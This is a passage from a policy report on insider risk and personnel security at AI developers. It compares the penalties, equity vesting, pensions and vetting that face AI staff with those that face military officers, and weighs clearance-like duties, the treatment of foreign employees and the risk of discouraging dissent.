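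A faster login, perhaps using a hardware key, would save her eight minutes a day and bring the total down to 16 minutes, even with the form. Across 1,000 engineers working 220 days a year, that would save about 29,000 hours. If their time is worth $200 an hour, the saving is almost $6 million a year, before counting any improvement in security.

The budget is a useful way to think about the problem, but nobody knows an employee's limit in advance. It presumably varies with the person, the deadline and whether the rule seems sensible. A penalty can raise the limit, because an engineer will put up with more if she expects to be caught. People may also tolerate a lot of inconvenience to protect something they consider dangerous, and some AI researchers consider their models dangerous. They may be less annoyed by ten minutes spent guarding model weights than by two minutes spent on a form they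 suspect nobody reads.

Companies can at least measure how much staff time security controls take. Before adding a control, the security team could time the existing ones and remove one that takes as long as the new control but protects less.

### Why mistakes, shortcuts and theft need separate evidence

Surveys of intentions are almost useless for studying mistakes, since nobody plans to make one. One 2021 survey found that monitoring reduced employees' intention to click on a phishing email, but that doesn't show that it reduced accidental clicks. Phishing experiments are much more informative because they record real errors, and their results favour warnings and easy reporting over lessons. However, they cover only mistakes caused by deception. A checklist or automated test may help an engineer avoid misconfiguring a server much more than it would help someone avoid falling for a phishing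 email.

The survey evidence is most relevant to shortcuts. In studies of breaches without malice, Trang and Brendel found that compliance had an average correlation of 0.36 with the certainty of a penalty and 0.24 with its severity. In a 2017 survey by Kuo and colleagues, nurses who expected to be caught and punished had weaker intentions to break the rules on patients' records, but the severity of the punishment made no significant difference. Nurses, like engineers, are skilled people who break such rules mainly because they are busy.

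Other results suggest that penalties do little to deter some very common shortcuts. Silic and colleagues found in 2017 that formal penalties, informal penalties and shame all failed to deter people from planning to use software their employer had not approved. Li and colleagues reported in 2021 that penalties had a negligible effect on personal internet use at work, probably because employees didn't expect serious punishment even if caught. A company that wants to penalise a habit shared by most of its staff first has to convince them that it will enforce the penalty.

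Harsh threats may make employees who already object to breaking the rules less willing to comply. In a 2010 study, severe penalties for internet abuse increased compliance only among employees with very weak personal objections to it, and reduced everyone else's intention to comply. Jaeger and colleagues found in 2021 that employees who favoured the security rules followed their own principles, while those who disliked the rules but obeyed them responded mostly to the severity of the punishment. An AI developer whose staff mostly believe in security might therefore do well to describe dismissal and lawsuits as responses to theft, and talk about ordinary lapses in a friendlier way.

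The meta-analysis offers only weak support for harsher penalties for malicious breaches. The average correlation for severity was 0.40, significantly higher than for other breaches. The correlation for certainty was lower than for other breaches, at 0.30, but that difference could be chance. Only one of the studies behind these figures clearly involved malice, and it was about illegally copying software. Trang and Brendel combined it with studies of partly malicious acts, such as unauthorised access. People who copy software to save a little money are a poor guide to how someone stealing model weights for a foreign government would respond to penalties.

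Angry employees may be harder to deter. Lowry and colleagues found in 2015 that the certainty, severity and speed of penalties had no significant influence on reactive computer abuse by employees. In a 2011 survey by Posey and colleagues, monitoring was associated with more computer abuse. Employers may have monitored the worst offenders more closely, or some employees may have retaliated because they resented being monitored. Joshua Schulte, who stole the CIA's hacking tools after a dispute at work, could easily have been someone penalties don't deter.

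*Going beyond deterrence* (2022) cites recent studies in which most employees were willing to share confidential or regulated information under certain circumstances. If that is right, a company cannot assume that deliberate breaches come from a few bad people whom better vetting would have excluded. But willingness in a study is weak evidence that employees would actually share the information, particularly when the study involves no real buyer or risk of prison.

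Experiments will probably never settle how to deter theft, because theft is too rare. Suppose one in 1,000 employees steals something important each year, and a company of 5,000 threatens a random half of its staff with a harsher penalty that halves their rate of theft. The company should expect 1.25 thefts a year in that half and 2.5 in the other. It would need about 19 years to tell that difference from chance with reasonable confidence, even if it discovered every theft. For deliberate breaches, companies have to rely on case histories, court records and judgement.

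### Practices with little evidence behind them

The same weakness affects personnel security as a whole. The journal version of Martin and Mercer's *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025) describes a field that relies heavily on established processes and customs, many of them based on limited evidence of effectiveness. Martin and Mercer consider the discipline immature and somewhat neglected compared with cyber security.

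These critics are specialists in the subject and have no obvious reason to disparage it. Their criticism applies to the organisations that AI developers are most often told to copy. The State Department has counted security incidents for decades, but that doesn't show that a five-year window deters better than a one-year window. The Air Force's testing reforms after Malmstrom are also unproven.

A practice may work even if no study has shown that it does. Checking references and closing the accounts of people who leave are cheap and sensible, so a company should not wait for a trial before doing either. It should require stronger evidence for practices that are expensive or that staff resent, such as intrusive monitoring, repeated training and large pay deductions.

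AI developers are well placed to produce better evidence on everyday breaches because they have detailed logs, thousands of employees between them, and many people who can run experiments. A developer could introduce a faster approved way to move files in a random half of its teams. It could then independently select another random half and tell staff in those teams how many people it had penalised for using unapproved routes. Comparing all four combinations after six months would show how much each measure reduced unapproved copying, and whether the two worked better together. The developer should also count voluntary reports of security problems over the same period, in case the warnings discouraged staff from making them.

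## How the incentives of AI staff differ from those of career officers

An officer who serves 20 years in the US military earns a pension for life, and one who resigns after 19 years normally gets none. An AI researcher can change employers twice in a year and become rich in less than four years at any of them. The same penalty can therefore ruin an officer but barely inconvenience a researcher, so AI developers cannot assume that rules designed for officers will work on their staff.

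This table compares a US military officer with an employee of an American AI developer:

| | Career officer | AI developer's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Published rates set by rank and length of service, plus allowances | Negotiated salary plus shares, which may be worth far more |
| Pension | For life after 20 years | Ordinary retirement savings |
| Job protection | Usually a hearing before a board of officers | Usually none beyond the contract and general employment law |
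| What a breach can cost | Rank, clearance, pension, liberty | Job, unvested shares, sometimes a lawsuit |
| Record | Follows the person to any cleared job | Stays with the employer unless somebody talks or sues |
| Criminal exposure | Military law and laws on classified information, which can cover shortcuts | Mostly trade-secret law, which rarely does |
| Outside offers | Good, but many depend on the clearance | Very good for well-known researchers |
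| Selection and training | Vetting before access, then years of training | Quick hiring for scarce skills |
| Loyalty | To the country, the service and the unit | To the company, to colleagues or to a belief about AI |

### Pay, shares and pensions

A lieutenant colonel with 18 years of service earns roughly $140,000 a year in basic pay, plus allowances for housing and food. Under the older retirement system, an officer who leaves after 20 years receives a yearly pension of half her average basic pay over her three best-paid years. Everyone who has joined since 2018 is in a newer system, which pays 40% but adds government contributions to a savings account that people keep if they leave early. The newer system therefore gives the military slightly less leverage over mid-career officers.

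OpenAI advertises salaries above $500,000 for some technical jobs, but the shares matter more. Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes an October 2025 sale in which more than 600 current and former employees sold an average of about $11 million in shares each. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. The others averaged about $8 million. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, so recent recruits could not take part. Rahmoune's (2026) *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* reports that OpenAI bought back $7 billion of shares from staff in August 2026.

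Anthropic's stock-market filing gives a better idea of how much staff could still lose. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, after subtracting what holders must pay to exercise them. About $50.1 billion of that had vested, and holders would normally forfeit the other $48.1 billion if they left. The filing does not show how the options are divided among staff, and a few early employees may hold a large share.

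The value of unvested shares can also change quickly. Anthropic arranged for some staff to sell shares at $25.91 in April 2026 and went public at $83 in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An employee with 100,000 unvested shares would have lost $2.6 million if dismissed in April and $8.3 million at the November price. The threat of dismissal therefore became a stronger deterrent without any change in the rules, and it would weaken just as quickly if the share price fell.

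Vesting can create a cliff much like the military's. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, a personal-finance guide, describes a common arrangement in technology companies in which nothing vests in the first year, a quarter vests on the first anniversary, and the rest vests over the next three years. An employee dismissed after 11 months loses all of the equity, just as an officer who leaves after 19 years loses the pension. But the employee passes the cliff after one year instead of 20.

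### Protection, records and the law

Before the military discharges an officer with 18 years of service for misconduct, she can normally defend herself to a board of officers. Most American private employers can dismiss someone the same day for any reason the law does not forbid. Officers are therefore harder to dismiss, and a hearing delays the penalty by months, but dismissal does them more damage.

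A company's freedom to dismiss people quickly is of limited use because a rival can hire them just as quickly, as OpenAI did with Barret Zoph. A career officer who loses a clearance, however, cannot do cleared work for any contractor either.

Criminal law adds to the difference. An officer who knowingly takes a classified document home to finish her work risks prosecution, while a researcher who does the same with her employer's code probably does not.

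### Selection, training and loyalty

The military can spend years teaching an officer its rules and checking that she follows them before giving her an important post. AI developers have been growing too fast for that. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, so at least 82% of its staff had worked there for less than two years. Many presumably learned good security habits elsewhere, but few had time to absorb Anthropic's own.

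Loyalty is harder to compare. Officers swear an oath to the Constitution and often serve alongside the same people for years, while AI staff may feel more loyal to a cause than to an employer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that many people at frontier companies care deeply about the catastrophic risks of AI, which gives them a reason to guard a dangerous model even when nobody is watching.

The same belief can turn people against the company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company went public, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. He called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Protesting is not a security breach, and the article does not suggest that he disclosed secrets. But a person who believes a company is endangering everyone may not care much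 about a bonus. Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI had already risked nearly $2 million to keep his right to criticise the company.

### The same breach in two careers

Suppose a career officer and an AI researcher each copy a restricted document to a personal laptop to finish some work at home. Both know this is against the rules, and neither shows the document to anyone. Both employers dismiss one in ten of the people they catch doing this.

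The officer is two years from her pension and is in the older system. If her three best years average $140,000, she will receive $70,000 a year, rising with inflation. Assuming she draws it for 40 years, and discounting future payments by 3% a year, it is worth about $1.5 million today. She would also lose an assumed $100,000 in earnings while she looked for other work, making $1.6 million in all. With a 20% chance of detection, her expected loss is:

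20% × 10% × $1.6 million = $32,000

The researcher earns $500,000 a year and has $20 million in shares, half of them vested. Her $10 million in vested shares is close to what the average OpenAI seller received, and Anthropic's options are also split roughly evenly between vested and unvested. As in the earlier example of a dismissed engineer, if a rival makes her an offer, she is back at work after a week and the rival replaces 90% of the unvested shares she lost, but no vested ones. Without an offer, she is out of work for six months and none of her lost shares are replaced.

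| What the researcher loses | Loss if dismissed | Expected loss, 5% detection | Expected loss, 20% detection | Expected loss, 50% detection | Detection needed to exceed officer's $32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of her shares, with a rival offer | $210,000 | $1,050 | $4,200 | $10,500 | Impossible |
| All unvested shares, with a rival offer | $1.01 million | $5,050 | $20,200 | $50,500 | 32% |
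| All unvested and a fifth of vested shares, with a rival offer | $3.01 million | $15,050 | $60,200 | $150,500 | 11% |
| All unvested shares, no rival offer | $10.25 million | $51,250 | $205,000 | $512,500 | 3% |

If both face a 20% chance of detection and the researcher has a rival offer, the officer has more to lose unless the company can also take about $590,000 of the researcher's vested shares, or 3% of the researcher's total. OpenAI's old exit terms would have let it take well over that amount, but the company rightly abandoned them.

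Whether the researcher has a rival offer matters much more than the forfeiture rules. If she has none, she has more to lose than the career officer once the company can withhold about 7% of her shares. A rival offer cuts the cost of losing all her unvested shares by 90%.

The officer's side of the calculation is also uncertain. A one-in-ten chance of dismissal is probably too high for a first lapse, since the State Department answers most first infractions with a letter. If the chance is one in 50, the officer's expected loss falls to $6,400, and the researcher who has a rival offer and would lose all her unvested shares has the larger expected loss once the chance of detection reaches 6%.

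The timing also exaggerates the officer's loss. After 20 years, she would probably keep most of her pension even if the military made her retire at a lower rank. If the lower rank cut her pension by 15%, she would lose about $240,000. A pension deters people most strongly just before they qualify for it, and a new lieutenant may hardly think about it.

Dollar amounts also don't show how much a loss would matter to each person. The officer could lose most of her wealth. In the second and fourth rows, the researcher keeps $10 million whatever happens, and could spend $300,000 a year from it without working again.

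### Whether AI staff have less to lose

Most AI staff are not in the position of a famous researcher who has sold many shares and gets calls from rival developers every month. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2026 may have almost all her wealth in unvested shares and be unknown to rivals. In the fourth row of the table, such a researcher has more than six times as much to lose as the officer.

Dismissal can be worse for staff on visas. Foreigners on the most common US visa for skilled workers generally have up to 60 days after losing their job to find a new sponsor or leave the country. A researcher with a child in a California school may worry more about having to leave than about losing her shares. That worry could also make her slower to report a mistake, so a developer that wants honest reports from foreign staff should tell them clearly that it will not dismiss them for an honest error.

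Reputation matters in a small field, since the people who might hire a researcher often know someone who worked with her. But gossip is a poor system of discipline. Former colleagues may criticize someone who was merely unpopular or overlook a theft by someone they liked, and the accused never gets a hearing.

Going public may weaken some of these pressures over time, because selling shares makes staff less afraid of losing a salary. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and many can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. These sales don't reduce what the company can take away, since vested shares already belonged to the staff.

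### Researchers, security engineers, contractors and executives

Researchers have the best outside offers and know the most valuable methods, which no company can make them forget. The most useful deterrent for them is probably the risk of losing unvested shares, because a rival that knew about a theft would hesitate to replace them.

Security engineers also have scarce skills, but employers hire them specifically to be trustworthy. One who lends out an administrator password has failed at the job, and a future employer would have good reason to care. Security engineers may also be able to switch off the monitoring that would catch them, so a company should have someone outside their team check their access.

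Contractors usually have no shares in the developer, so the threat of losing unvested shares would not deter them, and they may work for a firm that can move them to another client. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model through access given to a third-party contractor. A developer can put penalties in its contract with the supplying firm, but the person responsible for a breach may lose only a few weeks' work even if the firm loses a large contract. The developer therefore also needs to limit what each contractor can access.

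Money has the least effect on founders. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders is worth more than $20 billion and has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Each also planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the public offering, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A $5 million fine, which would ruin a career officer, would be 2% of that sale.

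Losing power would be a more serious consequence. Anthropic's co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so most of the board doesn't owe its seats to the founders. Those four directors would be the natural ones to act if an executive broke a security rule. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one class of shares also lets employees vote on certain limited matters.

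### The case for clearance-like duties

Some specialists want AI staff to accept duties like those of clearance holders: background checks, reporting of foreign contacts, continuous monitoring, and a record that other employers can see. One reason, which Nevo described, is that heavy security spending puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Jeffrey, who was then the director of Palisade Research and had worked on Anthropic's security team, made the same point in 2024 in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

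If one developer's vetting requires a candidate's bank records and another's doesn't, some candidates will choose the second developer. A common requirement would remove the second developer's hiring advantage. Gekker and colleagues list personnel vetting among the measures that need coordination between companies and government, because no single company can handle the threats that labs face from states.

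The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes its five staff tiers as the strongest imitation of government clearances that is feasible for a private company, but such a company cannot consult intelligence files. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that people might seek jobs there under false identities and that outsiders might pressure its employees to share data. A good background check might help against impostors, but threatening them with the loss of unvested shares is unlikely to help much.

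A shared record would also make ordinary penalties much stronger. In the example, removing the rival offer raises the researcher's loss from $1 million to more than $10 million, even though her employer punishes her no more harshly. No plausible increase in fines or forfeited bonuses would raise her loss as much.

### The case against them

If AI developers shared a record of security findings, a false finding would do more harm. A researcher who is wrongly accused today can go to a rival that believes her, but under a shared system she might have nowhere to go. It would help if an independent body could hear appeals before anything entered the record, but security clearance holders can already appeal, and they sometimes wait more than a year for the result.

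Strict personnel security could also make it harder to recruit AI staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership among allies in which US national security agencies would run personnel security. It acknowledges that vetting can involve questions about finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and that staff may need permission to attend a conference abroad. Someone with several job offers can avoid these conditions by choosing another employer. If every American developer imposed them, she could still go to a university or to another country.

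Collecting the answers also creates a risk, because the files could be stolen and used for blackmail. Jeffrey points out that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million US government personnel records, which included the kind of information that clearance applicants disclose about debts and relationships. A company that gathers the same details about its top researchers should therefore collect as little as it can and keep the files well away from its other systems.

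The sharpest dispute is over foreign staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* summarises reporting by The Information that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of US labs from the most advanced models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for all of them, and its foreign staff lost access too. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later.

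Just Security argues that excluding foreigners would give up much of America's advantage. It cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. A ban on foreign nationals would exclude a smaller share, because many of these researchers have become citizens and some are Americans who studied abroad. Even a much smaller loss would hurt, and China is trying to recruit the same people.

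The article proposes vetting people by access and conduct rather than nationality. Most staff would need only basic checks. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would answer questions about travel and business ties, and the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. Most foreign researchers could keep working, though Chinese nationals might still need individual export licences and could not do controlled work while they waited.

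State law makes it difficult even to screen applicants. California gives job applicants the right to request a copy of certain background reports prepared by outside firms. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. His concern is fair for real spies, but an innocent applicant who cannot see the report cannot correct it. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. This would protect the government's sources but leave the applicant with even less to challenge.

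Clearance-like duties could also discourage dissent. A researcher who needs the government's approval to work in her field may hesitate to criticise its AI policy. Anthropic has told investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and visa decisions that affect its employees, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. Staff could therefore reasonably fear that officials would use vetting to punish their employer.

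Supporters can answer that an outside authority may protect dissenters from their managers, as an independent reviewer might have done in Leopold Aschenbrenner's case. But independent review doesn't require giving the government the power to end someone's career, especially a power that courts can barely question.

Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the threat from insiders, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

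Strict duties seem best limited to the small number of people who can move model weights or switch off safeguards, with much lighter duties for everyone else. Keeping this group small limits the damage to recruitment and makes careful appeals practical. The main weakness is that many researchers outside the group know valuable training methods. A shared record containing only thefts confirmed by an independent body would deter some of them from taking those methods to a rival, without requiring thousands of people to disclose their debts. Before going further, a developer could follow *Closing the AI Security Gap* and survey its staff about which restrictions they would accept. Their answers might be too optimistic or too pessimistic, but they would show which rules people resent most.

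### Which lessons depend on a long career

The State Department counts security incidents over five years, which suits a workforce that stays long enough for a pattern to appear. At a company where most people have been employed for less than two years, a five-year count is in effect a permanent record, and a careless person can get a clean record by changing jobs. A 12-month count would suit an AI developer better. Reporting incidents to a promotion board is also less effective where people get promoted by joining a competitor.

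AI staff have no close equivalent to the threat of losing a pension either. Unvested shares can provide some of the same deterrent, but only if rival developers stop replacing the shares that new hires forfeit. Unlike an officer's pension, the banks' pay deductions do not depend on 20 years of service.

Other lessons apply to almost any workforce. Engineers might hide their weaknesses, as the missile officers did, if managers used every reported error in performance reviews. A team leader protecting a talented researcher might keep concerns inside the team, as Jack Teixeira's supervisors did.

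The CIA found it hard to hold managers responsible after they had moved on, and an AI company could find it even harder because its executives can leave for a rival at any time. A record of who accepted each security exception will not deter a manager who plans to leave unless the company can still withhold something she wants.
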